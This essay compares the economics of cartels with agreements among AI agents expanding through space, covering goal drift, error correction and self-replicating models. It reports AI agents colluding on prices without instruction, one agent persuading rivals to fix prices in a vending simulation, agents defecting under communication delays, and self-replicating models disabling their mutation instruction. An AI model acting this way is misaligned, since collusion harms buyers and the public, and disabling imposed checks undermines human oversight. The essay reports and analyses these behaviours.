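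A firm can't win many customers with a discount without telling many customers about it. If the chance that a rival hears of any one discount is *p*, the chance that it hears of at least one out of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63 per cent when 100 customers get discounts and 99.996 per cent when 1,000 do. Stigler concluded that cartel members would charge small buyers the agreed price while secretly giving discounts to a few large ones.

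Members can also watch where customers go, but some customers switch sellers for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may have been unlucky to lose 20 out of 50, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 has almost certainly been cheated. A cartel member must likewise decide whether it has lost too many customers for chance to explain.

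Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rivals became suspicious. In one case with ten sellers and 100 regular buyers, each buyer has a 90 per cent chance of staying with its usual seller. A cheat could take extra business worth about 5 per cent of its normal sales from each rival, or about 50 per cent in all. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29 per cent. But one of the firms supplying the information may be the cheat.

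Stigler thought the best remedy for secret discounts was to fix each member's share of the market, inspect everyone's output, and make any firm that sold too much compensate the rest, so that a firm would gain nothing by offering one. Cartels also do well when selling to governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member can see who undercut whom. Stigler had only modest evidence. In the American steel industry in 1939, for example, the products with the largest average discounts were also those whose prices varied most between buyers, as he would expect where information was poor.

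### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars could hold a cartel together, whereas Stigler saw them as its collapse. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether the price fell because a member cheated or because demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

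No firm ever cheats in this model, and each can work out that the others have no reason to. So when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still start a price war, because if they let a low price pass whenever they believed no one had cheated, a firm could overproduce without risking punishment, and that belief would soon be wrong.

Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version with two firms, in which demand disappears entirely in some periods with probability μ. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it, so any such period sets off a price war of *T* periods. The value of belonging to the cartel is then

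*V* = (1 − μ)(π/2) / (1 − (1 − μ)δ − μδ^(*T*+1)),

and the war is long enough to deter cheating if

δ(1 − δ^*T*)*V* ≥ π/2.

The left side is what a firm loses in the war, and the right side is the extra profit from cheating once. The table shows the results for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Chance of a slump in each period | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of time spent at war |
|---|---|---|
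| 10 per cent | 2 periods | 17 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 4 periods | 55 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 8 periods | 76 per cent |
| 45 per cent | no war is long enough | – |

These firms are patient enough that they would easily cooperate if they could see each other's prices, since two firms need a discount factor of only 0.5. Poor information alone makes them spend much of their time in price wars, and if it is poor enough, they can't cooperate at all. When the chance of a slump is above one half, cooperation is impossible however patient the firms are.

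### Why booms are dangerous

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, assume that firms can see demand perfectly and find a different threat to cartels. A boom increases the gain from cheating, which depends on the size of the market today, but not the punishment, which depends on average future profits.

Suppose two firms normally share a profit of 100 per period, and each would lose future profits worth 80 if cooperation ended. Cheating in a normal period brings an extra 50, so neither firm cheats. In a boom the joint profit could be 200, and cheating would bring an extra 100. To preserve the cartel, the firms have to cut their price until the joint profit is no more than 160. In the simplest version of the model, once demand passes a certain level, the price falls as demand rises.

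Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in the American cement industry, where prices tended to fall in booms and rise in downturns. But in studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, some cartels broke up in booms and others in downturns, though unstable demand was generally bad for cartels. General economic conditions had little visible effect in most of the individual industries studied, perhaps because well-organised cartels learned to adjust to changes that everyone could see.

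The Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways in the 1880s, shows how hard it is to choose between these theories. The railways agreed on freight rates, fought price wars, and agreed again. One historian of the cartel thought it failed repeatedly because members cheated. Porter thought the price wars deterred members from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed out that the wars came when demand was high.

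### How long cartels last

Across the nine samples of cartels that Levenstein and Suslow compare, the average life ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported, have the longest average. Individual cartels vary widely. Among 42 international cartels that American and European authorities caught in the 1990s, many lasted a single year, about twice as many lasted between four and six, and a few lasted more than 15. About 60 per cent of new American firms in one large study left their industry within five years, so cartels are not unusually fragile for businesses.

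The De Beers diamond cartel survived for a hundred years before its first breakdown. Demand for diamonds fell little when the price rose, so there was a lot of profit to share. The cartel sold through a joint agency, so individual producers did not set prices and had little room to offer secret discounts. Diamond miners had also worked together on property rights and production problems before they tried to control prices. The largest firm's share of the market fell only from nearly 100 per cent in 1880 to 80 per cent in 1994.

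At the other extreme, producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, tried to fix prices in January 1990 and had given up by November. One major producer refused to raise its prices, and the others could not keep theirs up without its cooperation.

Three of the nine samples, including the one from the 1990s, contain only cartels that the authorities prosecuted. The others cover mainly legal cartels, which often left public records. Economists have disagreed about whether studying only discovered cartels makes the average duration look too short or too long. Some argued that undetected cartels must live longer, because detection doesn't end them early. Others replied that the shortest-lived cartels vanish before anyone notices them, so the known ones are unusually durable. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…*, show that if all cartels face the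 same yearly risks of collapse and discovery, studying only discovered cartels doesn't bias the average.

Caught cartels give a biased picture of how long cartels last when some are more stable than others. Suppose half of all new cartels have a 50 per cent chance of collapsing each year and half have a 5 per cent chance, and the authorities catch 10 per cent of the surviving cartels of both kinds each year. The average cartel then lasts 4.4 years. But the stable ones survive longer, so they make up nearly nine tenths of those caught, and the average caught cartel lasts 6.3 years. Harrington and Wei estimate that the actual bias is modest. After correcting for it, they put the chance that a cartel collapses or is discovered at 17 per cent a year, which implies an average life of about six years. At that rate, roughly one cartel in six would last ten years.

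A long life isn't proof of success, because some cartels exist on paper for years with little effect on prices.

### What ends them

Cheating brings down fewer cartels than Stigler's account suggests. Levenstein and Suslow closely examined about 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. Newcomers ended just over a third of the episodes, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. War and legal action accounted for another quarter, and cheating for fewer than one in ten. Broader surveys attribute between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement, without separating the two.

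Cheating is still a serious threat. The cartels that lasted had usually put a lot of effort into preventing it, and they seldom relied on price wars, which hurt every member. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives known as "the masters" set the general terms, and "the sherpas" below them exchanged sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a company that had sold less than its quota. American sugar refiners ran an institute that worked much like a court, where an accused firm could defend itself.

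Such arrangements take time to learn. Swedish brewers negotiated for about ten years without much success before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. Its successor, founded in 1906, lasted fifty years.

A cartel can collapse when its members lose the means to punish cheating, as happened in the bromine industry. The American company Dow had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in their regions as soon as it realised this.

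Disputes over terms are harder to prevent, because a bargain that suited everyone at first may not suit them after costs or demand change. Experience helps prevent these disputes too. The threat from newcomers tends to grow, because the longer a high price lasts, the more time and reason outsiders have to enter. Shipping cartels fought certain newcomers with price wars that typically halved fares to the affected ports and lasted about three months.

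### OPEC and its quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, is the best-known cartel still operating. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their survey because its members are governments, which care about political influence and economic stability as well as profit. No court can break it up, and new competitors need oil fields to enter the market. Judged by what makes private cartels last, OPEC should be stable, and as an organisation it has been.

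OPEC's quotas have been much weaker. It began setting them in 1982, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that it exceeded them about 96 per cent of the time up to 2009. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia kept the price of oil up by cutting its own output while others exceeded their limits. It gave up in late 1985 and raised production, and the price fell by more than half within months.

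In 2016 OPEC formed a wider alliance, OPEC+, with Russia and other producers. In March 2020 Russia refused to cut output further, and Saudi Arabia responded by increasing its own output just as the pandemic was sharply reducing demand. A month of very low prices brought the alliance back together, and it agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, its largest cut ever. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

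Iraq and Kazakhstan kept exceeding their limits, and the alliance had them publish schedules for later cuts to make up the excess. In 2025 eight members, led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, raised output month after month, then paused the increases for the first quarter of 2026. Some analysts saw the increases as punishment for overproducers, and others as an attempt to win back customers from producers outside the alliance. As with the railways, outsiders have difficulty telling whether a cartel is enforcing its agreement or abandoning it.

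### Pricing programs and AI agents

Software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let pairs of simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices, saw what both had charged in the previous period, and learned which responses earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The pairs typically earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

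The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices climbed back to their earlier level over the next several periods. More competitors weakened the effect, as the cartel condition implies. The share of the extra profit fell to 64 per cent with three programs and 56 per cent with four. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, far more than most real markets would allow.

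Language models don't need that much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet the agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. They often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. When the researchers added a brief remark to the instructions that lower prices usually sell more, the agents charged less, though still above the competitive level.

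Agents that can talk to each other may propose a cartel. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices, including $3 for a bottle of water.

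## Where the comparison with cartels holds and where it fails

An agreement among distant agents to leave stars unclaimed resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. Unsettled space is like the market, which is worth more to the members as a group if each takes less of it. An acquisitive agent is like a firm that secretly sells more than its quota, and a race in which every agent grabs whatever it can reach is like a price war.

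In *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an online discussion about AI systems in general, one participant defines collusion as cooperation that is contrary to human values and applies the word to both price-fixing businesses and AIs. That definition classifies agreements by whom they harm, so it doesn't help much in predicting how long they last. For that, it matters whether the things that break cartels would also break an agreement between agents at different stars.

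### What carries over

The temptation is the same in both cases. Assadi describes a collective action problem as one in which a single party gets all the benefit of an action while a group bears at least some of the cost. Suppose a star is worth 10 to an agent that burns it now, but would be worth 30 if everyone waited for a colder universe and then shared it equally. With *N* members, an agent that burns the star gains

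10 − 30/*N*.

A member that cheats loses 5 in a group of two but gains 7 in a group of ten. A cartel firm that exceeds its quota is in the same position, because it keeps the money from its extra sales while the lower price hurts every member. In both cases, a larger group makes cheating more attractive.

Slow detection also makes cooperation harder in both cases, and the delays are much longer between stars. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (2020) gives the example of Alice on Earth and Bob on Mars, who each choose whether to cooperate before news of the other's choice can arrive. They are in the same position as the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who are questioned in separate rooms. Agents 1,000 light years apart are in this position whenever they decide within 1,000 years of each other.

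Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, calculate how much delay an agreement can stand. In their model, two players each have an agent at every one of *n* locations. The locations become active one at a time in random order, and the two agents there play a prisoner's dilemma once. An agent that sees its opponent grab sends out an alarm, and the agents on its side grab from the moment they receive it. If the alarm takes at most τ rounds to reach every location, cooperation is stable when

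*b* ≤ *c* + (*c* − *a*) · (*n* − τ)(*n* − τ − 1) / ((2*n* − τ)(τ + 1)),

where *b* is the payoff for grabbing while the other side shows restraint, *c* is the payoff when both show restraint, and *a* is the payoff when both grab. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3 and 1) and 100 locations, the agreement can stand a delay of up to 28 rounds. For very large numbers of locations, the limit is about 29 per cent of the length of the game. If the alarm takes as long as the game itself, cooperation is impossible.

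Mordo and colleagues find that cooperation can become easier as a network like the internet grows, because a few well-connected hubs keep delays short. Space has no such shortcuts. Settlers travelling at half the speed of light take twice as long as a warning to cross the same distance, so a warning sent across the whole region would take half the time needed to settle it. By this measure, an agreement would hold only if settlement advanced at less than about 29 per cent of light speed, however large the region. This is a rough guide at best, because settlers reach stars in an expanding wave, not in random order.

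Language models exploit delays even when nobody suggests it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of models played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, and each could change its choice every second. The models knew how long the delay was, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward. Mutual cooperation fell substantially when the delay was five or ten seconds. In one game, an agent took its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of "patience" and chose to defect.

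At delays of 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that retaliation took so long that fewer cycles of exploitation and revenge began. I don't find this very reassuring about distant agents, because the researchers had given the models very agreeable personalities, and the models often went back to cooperating soon after they defected.

Disputes over terms would also be harder to settle. Swedish brewers negotiated for about ten years before they formed a cartel that worked. Two agents on opposite sides of the Milky Way would need a million years to exchange ten offers.

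Newcomers threaten both cartels and agreements between agents in space. A cartel's high prices attract new firms, and any agent that never signed an agreement can claim an unclaimed star. Newcomers will be rare if other civilisations are rare, but the agents in an agreement might have no way to stop one that did appear. A cartel can sell below cost until a new firm runs out of money, but that wouldn't work against a newcomer in empty space, which needs no customers and only has to arrive. Agents could use force instead. A reader of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argued that an established AI would destroy rivals with competing goals while they were young, but it could do this only to rivals that started within its reach.

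The average lifetime of cartels does not carry over to agreements between star systems. At the yearly risk of 17 per cent that Harrington and Wei estimate for cartels, an agreement would have about one chance in 10^81 of lasting 1,000 years, and agents 600 light years apart need 1,200 years to exchange a question and an answer. Firms face new products, new managers and changing costs every year, and mature star systems might not. But an agreement with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk of failure below about 0.00007 per cent, and no human institution has existed long enough for us to know whether that is possible.

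### Courts, regulators and binding terms

Members of an illegal cartel can't enforce their agreement in court, and hiding their records from regulators makes it harder for them to check on each other. Distant agents would have no regulator to hide from, so they could inspect each other openly. They might also have ways to bind themselves that firms lack.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* gives merging as an example of how AIs could coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. Firms can merge too, but competition authorities often block mergers that would create a monopoly.

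Agents could also put down deposits. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for environmental treaties, under which each country would place a large sum in escrow and lose it for breaking the terms. Neighbouring agents might do the same by putting some of their stars under each other's control. This would be risky for an illegal cartel, because whoever held the deposits could report the cartel.

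*Far Coordination* proposes a way for agents to coordinate without exchanging messages. Agents that run the same calculation on the same facts will get the same answer at any distance, so copies of one founder could use a shared rule to work out which of them should settle each star. But agents at different stars see different events, and a variant with a changed program no longer runs the same calculation. The method can therefore keep loyal copies from getting in each other's way but can't restrain a disloyal one.

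*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubts that AIs have such a large advantage. An agent could copy its partner and run the copy in many situations to test whether it keeps its promises, but containing the copy safely would be hard for AIs for the same reasons it is hard for people. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but people already resemble each other at least as closely and still often fail to cooperate. Binding terms may therefore give agents an advantage over cartels, but how much they help depends on whether agents can check them.

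### Rivals and copies

Each member of a cartel wants profit for itself, whereas copies of one founder might all want the same thing for the whole universe. Assadi points out that a group whose members share a goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense. Its members could still have trouble sharing information or overseeing joint work.

Partly shared aims may be enough to make restraint the better choice. Suppose an agent values its neighbour's payoff at a fraction *k* of its own. With the earlier payoffs, if the neighbour shows restraint, the agent gets 3 + 3*k* from restraint and 5 from grabbing. If the neighbour grabs, it gets 5*k* from restraint and 1 + *k* from grabbing. Restraint is better in both cases once *k* exceeds two thirds.

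Unselfish agents can still fail to cooperate if they disagree about what is good. In Assadi's example, a socialist and a conservative both want to benefit the public by handing out political literature. They won't share a printing press, even if sharing would let each print more, because each thinks the other's pamphlets do harm. Two socialists would share one. An agent that wants happy lives and another that wants beautiful but empty galaxies would be like the socialist and the conservative.

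Wright and colleagues use "supercivilization" for a large set of distant civilisations that resemble each other because they share an origin, not because they coordinate. This resemblance could keep the peace without any agreement, but only as long as the civilisations stayed alike.

Agents with separate origins might also come to share aims. Assadi suggests that some disagreements about values are really disagreements about facts, which better knowledge would settle. If there are moral truths that reason can discover, intelligent agents might all discover them. Neither possibility is certain, and an agent that discovered a moral truth would still have to care about it.

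### Who loses from the agreement

A cartel profits at the expense of buyers, who have good reason to report it, sue it or look for other suppliers. An agreement that includes every agent would have no buyers to exploit. The nearest equivalent would be the minds that might have lived around the unclaimed stars, who can't complain or offer anyone a better deal because they don't exist. If the agents are AIs and people lose by their agreement, people are in the buyers' position.

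Without buyers, agents also lose a source of information about cheating. In Stigler's theory, a firm can't give many customers a discount without some rival hearing about it, but an empty star has nobody to report the agent that takes it. Buyers also limit how much a cheating firm can sell, while an acquisitive agent can keep taking stars as long as any are within reach.

### Cheats that never decided to cheat

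A cartel tries to make cheating unprofitable, which works if its members calculate profits sensibly. An acquisitive variant may have a changed goal or a faulty program, so it may expand despite a threat of punishment that deterred its ancestor.

A cartel of 1,000 equal firms could probably tolerate one small firm that ignored the rules, but an agreement among 1,000 equal agents might not survive one agent doing the same. If that agent doubled its holdings every century while the others' holdings stayed the same, and there were enough unclaimed stars for it to take, it would own more than all the others together after 1,000 years.

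Punishment can support cooperation without deterring anyone if it leaves offenders with fewer resources for copying themselves. *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) simulates a population in which some members contribute to a common pool, some take without contributing, and some punish the takers at their own expense. Takers made up a larger share of the population when fines arrived late, and longer delays made punishment less effective. So delay can weaken punishment's effect on which agents multiply, as well as its deterrent effect.

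### When the cheat keeps its gain

The main difference is how long the gain from cheating lasts. A cheating firm earns extra profit only until its rivals find out and cut their prices, whereas an agent that takes a star may keep it for as long as the star shines.

Let *G* be the yearly benefit an agent gets from breaking the agreement, starting now and lasting forever. Let *P* be the yearly loss that the other agents impose on it, starting after *D* years and also lasting forever. If the agent discounts the future at a rate *r*, the gain is worth *G*/*r* today and the loss is worth *P*e^(−*rD*)/*r*. The agreement holds if

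*P*e^(−*rD*) ≥ *G*.

Suppose the loss from punishment is three times the gain from cheating. If punishment begins after 8.4 years, one round trip to the nearest star at light speed, the agreement holds at discount rates up to about 13 per cent a year. If it begins after 100,000 years, the agreement holds only at rates up to about 0.001 per cent a year.

For a cheat whose gain stops when the punishment starts, as in a cartel, the condition is

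(*P* + *G*)e^(−*rD*) ≥ *G*.

The table shows the highest yearly discount rate at which each kind of agreement holds.

| Yearly loss | Delay | Gain ends when punishment starts | Gain lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gain | 8.4 years | 4.8 per cent | never holds |
| Equal to the gain | 8.4 years | 8.3 per cent | zero |
| 3 times the gain | 8.4 years | 16.5 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
| 10 times the gain | 8.4 years | 28.5 per cent | 27.4 per cent |
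| Half the gain | 100,000 years | 0.0004 per cent | never holds |
| 3 times the gain | 100,000 years | 0.0014 per cent | 0.0011 per cent |

If the punishment is severe, it matters little whether the cheat keeps its gain. Patience can then offset any delay in the punishment, because an agent with a low enough discount rate cares almost as much about a loss in 100,000 years as about one today. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof by Fudenberg and others that players can cooperate even when they observe each other's actions late, provided they wait long enough before responding.

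If *P* is smaller than *G*, the agent gains more every year than it loses, so it would break the agreement even if it didn't discount the future at all. In the earlier example of ten chemical firms, a firm that undercut the others made an extra $35,000 a month and then lost its honest profit of $4,000 a month. The cartel could survive because the extra $35,000 soon stopped. If the firm could have kept making it forever, the threat of losing $4,000 a month would not have deterred it at any discount rate. The same is true of any cartel of three or more equal firms.

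Some real firms keep part of what they gain by cheating on a cartel, for instance when customers who have switched suppliers don't switch back. And some breaches between stars bring only temporary gains. In Forethought's example of Earl and Andy, Andy's gain from cheating would stop about two million years later, when Earl found out. If Andy's yearly loss after that equalled his earlier yearly gain, he would stay honest at any discount rate below about 0.000035 per cent a year. A patient Andy might therefore trade honestly, but the same loss would not stop him from seizing an unclaimed galaxy that he could keep.

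Reinvestment makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent uses its new star to claim others, so that *G* grows by 0.01 per cent a year while *P* stays the same. If *P* starts at three times *G*, *G* overtakes it after about 11,000 years. A very patient agent gives great weight to the years after that, so patience now gives it more reason to grab.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, make an agent easier to deter from expanding. With the logarithmic benefits that Vallstrom considers typical, an agent with 10^11 stars gains less than 3 per cent by doubling its holdings, so the threat of losing a modest amount of trade could deter it. An agent that values the number of happy lives gains 100 per cent, so the threatened loss would have to be far larger.

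### Arms control, fisheries and tumours

Arms control is a better comparison than cartels when cheating brings lasting gains. A state that secretly builds missiles despite a treaty still has them after its rivals find out, and the missiles make that state harder to punish. Stars pose the same problem because they are both what the agents compete for and a source of power.

Arms control also shows how rewards can help when force is unavailable. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds trying to build weapons. Distant agents could withhold knowledge or trade in the same way. But there are fewer than 200 states, and unlike distant agents, they can send inspectors within days and negotiate face to face.

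A shared fishery is a better model of the resource. In "The Tragedy of the Commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only state control or private property could prevent overuse. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that managed without either. Besides the fishers of Alanya, Assadi mentions farmers in Switzerland and Japan who share common land, and others in Spain and the Philippines who share scarce water. Their rules protect a resource all members use, without burdening outsiders.

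Hanson called unclaimed space a commons for the same reason. But fish breed, so a fishery can recover even if the community catches a cheat late, while a star burned for rocket fuel can't. Fishers and farmers also meet their neighbours constantly and can usually tell who belongs to the group.

The cells of a body are the closest parallel to agents copied from a single founder. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. A tumour begins with mutations that make a cell divide when it should not. The cell does not decide to cheat, and its descendants inherit the fault. Most of the policing is local. Cells repair their own DNA and can kill themselves if the damage is too great, and immune cells attack many of the abnormal cells that remain.

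A larger group doesn't have to have more failures. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. This is encouraging for a founder that plans to make many copies of itself, but the safeguards in people are imperfect, and about four in ten Americans develop cancer during their lives.

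The comparison with cells is too optimistic. Signals cross a body in seconds or minutes but take years to travel between stars. A tumour nearly always dies with its host, whereas an acquisitive agent could outlive the civilisation that produced it. Evolution also developed the body's defences over hundreds of millions of years, as countless animals died when their defences failed, while a founder that spreads through space may have only one attempt to get its defences right.

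### Feature by feature

The table compares an agreement among distant agents with an ordinary illegal cartel. The features aren't equally important, because an otherwise stable agreement can fail if the lasting gain from breaking it is larger than the punishment.

| Feature of the agreement | Compared with a cartel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binding terms | More stable, if agents can check them | Members of a cartel can't go to court |
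| No regulator | More stable | Members can keep records and inspect openly |
| Shared aims | More stable while they last | Copies may want the same thing everywhere |
| No outside buyers | Could be either | Nobody has a reason to break the agreement from outside, but nobody reports cheats |
| Very patient members | More stable only if the loss exceeds the gain | Patience cancels delay but not a weak punishment |
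| Slow detection | Less stable | News takes years or longer to arrive |
| Many members | Less stable | A settled galaxy could have billions, and one failure may be enough |
| Slow negotiation | Less stable | Members can't easily adjust the terms |
| Newcomers | Could be either | They may be rare, but a price war can't drive them out |
| Variants that never agreed | Less stable | Threats may not deter them, and they can multiply |
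| Gains that last | Less stable | A settler may keep what it took after the others find out |

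## Whether acquisitive variants would arise and whether expansion favours them

Selection cannot act among a founder's copies while they are identical, so acquisitive variants would have to come from later changes to the copies or from other founders.

### How well storage protects a goal

Computers guard data against damage by storing extra copies and comparing them. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of failing in a year. An agent keeps three copies and once a year sets every bit to the value that most of the copies hold. A bit is then set wrongly only if at least two of its copies have failed, which has a probability of about 3*p*², or three in 10^12. With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability falls to about 10*p*³, or one in 10^17.

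The table assumes that an agent at each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars stores its goals in a file of ten billion bits, with one vote a year for a million years.

| Copies at each star | Chance that a given bit changes in a year | Expected changes across the galaxy in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10^12 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 10 billion |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 35,000 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10^28 | 0.13 |
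| 11 | 4.6 in 10^34 | 0.0000005 |

With nine copies at each star, probably no file in the galaxy would be altered in a million years. But that estimate depends on the copies failing independently. If a bug in the voting program had one chance in 10^12 a year of changing all the copies at a star together, there would be about 100,000 such failures across the galaxy over that time, however many copies each star kept. Comparing files with neighbouring stars would catch many of these some years later.

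In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that error correction could help an institution run by AIs pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They think artificial general intelligence would make it possible to store complex values digitally, keep the record accurate, and guard against large-scale damage by keeping copies in many places. They expect that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt such an institution. Assadi adds that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI need not age, and if its goals drifted, it might be possible to reset it to an earlier state.

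For a civilisation spread over many stars, "intelligent action" is a large exception because it covers attacks by neighbours and anything the agents decide to do to themselves. A later response to the essay accepted that values could survive in storage, but warned that some safeguards designed for roughly human-level digital minds would fail with a superintelligence.

A commenter in an online discussion of *The Control Problem* raised a sharper objection. Someone had suggested that an AI with the right goals could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe, and the commenter replied that such codes don't work across all the levels at which a system operates. They can keep a file intact, but they don't ensure that the machine built from it does what its designer wanted.

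Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes one way self-replicating probes could deteriorate even if their stored data never changed. Each probe carries machines that build the next probe's machines, and no machine cuts or welds perfectly. Worn or inaccurate tools make worse tools, so quality could fall with each generation. Living cells face the same problem because ribosomes, which make proteins, are partly made of proteins. If the ribosomes are accurate enough, their errors settle at a steady level. Otherwise, errors build up until the cell can no longer make proteins.

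In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes loses 5 per cent of its function, and a probe with less than a tenth of its original function can't reproduce. Probes that hop 5 light years at a time take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100, and they never get past 225 light years. Kowald leaves open whether better probes could be built, but argues that mortal designers would accept the decline because cruder probes reproduce faster and nobody alive at the launch would see the distant ones arrive. An agent that doesn't age would have no such reason to accept it. The errors in this model also weaken the probes, so such errors would do more to stop expansion than to produce successful acquisitive agents.

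### Changes that leave every bit intact

Storage protects goals best when they are kept in a file separate from the rest of the agent's mind. In today's neural networks, whatever serves as a goal is mixed with knowledge in the same numbers. Learning changes those numbers, so an agent that learned about its new star might also change what it wanted. It could avoid this by refusing to learn, but then it would be worse at settling there.

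Even if rules are copied perfectly, colonies can end up following different policies because they interpret the rules differently. Suppose every copy has a rule to leave inhabited stars alone, and two colonies 50 light years apart each find a planet with similar, unforeseen chemistry, halfway between a mineral and a microbe. One colony decides that its planet is inhabited, and the other decides that its planet isn't. Each can then teach its own interpretation to its descendants.

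Self-redesign is harder to protect than storage because the new mind is supposed to be better at engineering while wanting the same things, so the agent can't check it by comparing the two versions bit by bit. If the agent at each star in the galaxy redesigned itself once every thousand years, there would be 10^14 redesigns in a million years. For an even chance that none produced an acquisitive agent, each would need a failure rate below about seven in 10^15. Nobody knows how to test a redesign to that standard, although a mathematical proof about the new version's goals might meet it.

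An agent could also become more acquisitive by installing software from other agents. Berglas compared AIs exchanging software modules to bacteria passing each other small loops of DNA, which can spread even when they don't benefit the cell that passes them on. A module broadcast from another star might make engines 1 per cent more efficient and also make its host slightly more inclined to launch probes. Agents could inspect it first, but those that installed it without much checking would get the better engines sooner.

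Finally, no agent's aims need to change if agents with different aims set out in the first place. Another civilisation might send its own probes, or several AI projects on one planet might launch within the same century. Some might choose to copy themselves quickly. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes self-replicating probes as the best way for a civilisation to expand by producing many offspring quickly. Error correction would prevent new variation, but it would also preserve acquisitive agents as faithfully as restrained ones, which strengthens the inheritance that selection needs.

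### Guarding against drift

The reader of Berglas's essay who expected an established AI to destroy its rivals while they were still young also expected it to protect its own goal against drift, because both would lead to more paperclips in the long run. This is a good answer to Berglas's comparison with a balanced pencil, because a pencil can't notice that it is tipping.

The reply is strongest for simple goals. Another reader pointed out that an AI might want paperclips now, many more paperclips later, and a variety of designs. It would then be unclear which variants to remove, since a copy that put off all production for a billion years might have abandoned the group's goal or might be pursuing it more patiently than the others. A restrained agent has the same difficulty with a neighbour that launches more probes than usual, since the neighbour might be acquisitive or might be replacing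 lost probes.

Guarding the goal also takes resources, and a variant that stopped guarding it could spend them on growth. Even a tiny advantage could matter in a long enough race. A founder would therefore have to protect the safeguards as well as the goal, for instance by having neighbours inspect each other's.

### What happened when language models copied themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what a digital replicator keeps and loses. Hintze built small language models that reproduce by writing out a program. When run, the program trains a new model to write it out in turn. The models choose each character partly at random, so they sometimes make mistakes, which their offspring inherit.

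In a population of 100 models competing for computing power, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent over 16 generations. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and both spread through the whole population.

Hintze then gave a lineage 100 facts that its models could recite but that did nothing to help them reproduce. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the models answered 84 of the questions correctly. Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title, many of its words and eventually about 40 per cent of its length, so it took fewer resources to copy. A goal that does not help an agent spread could be lost in the same way. Assadi similarly predicts that agents will lose goals that no longer help them compete, as whales lost their feet.

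A different experiment supports the opposite view. In it, a model's offspring inherited its internal numbers directly, and the program that copied them also made random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out, but 12 stopped mutating altogether. In each of these 12, the models had come to insert a character that turned the instruction to mutate into a comment, so the computer ignored it. Natural selection favoured models that copied themselves perfectly because none of their offspring had fatal errors, and so it removed the variation that it needs.

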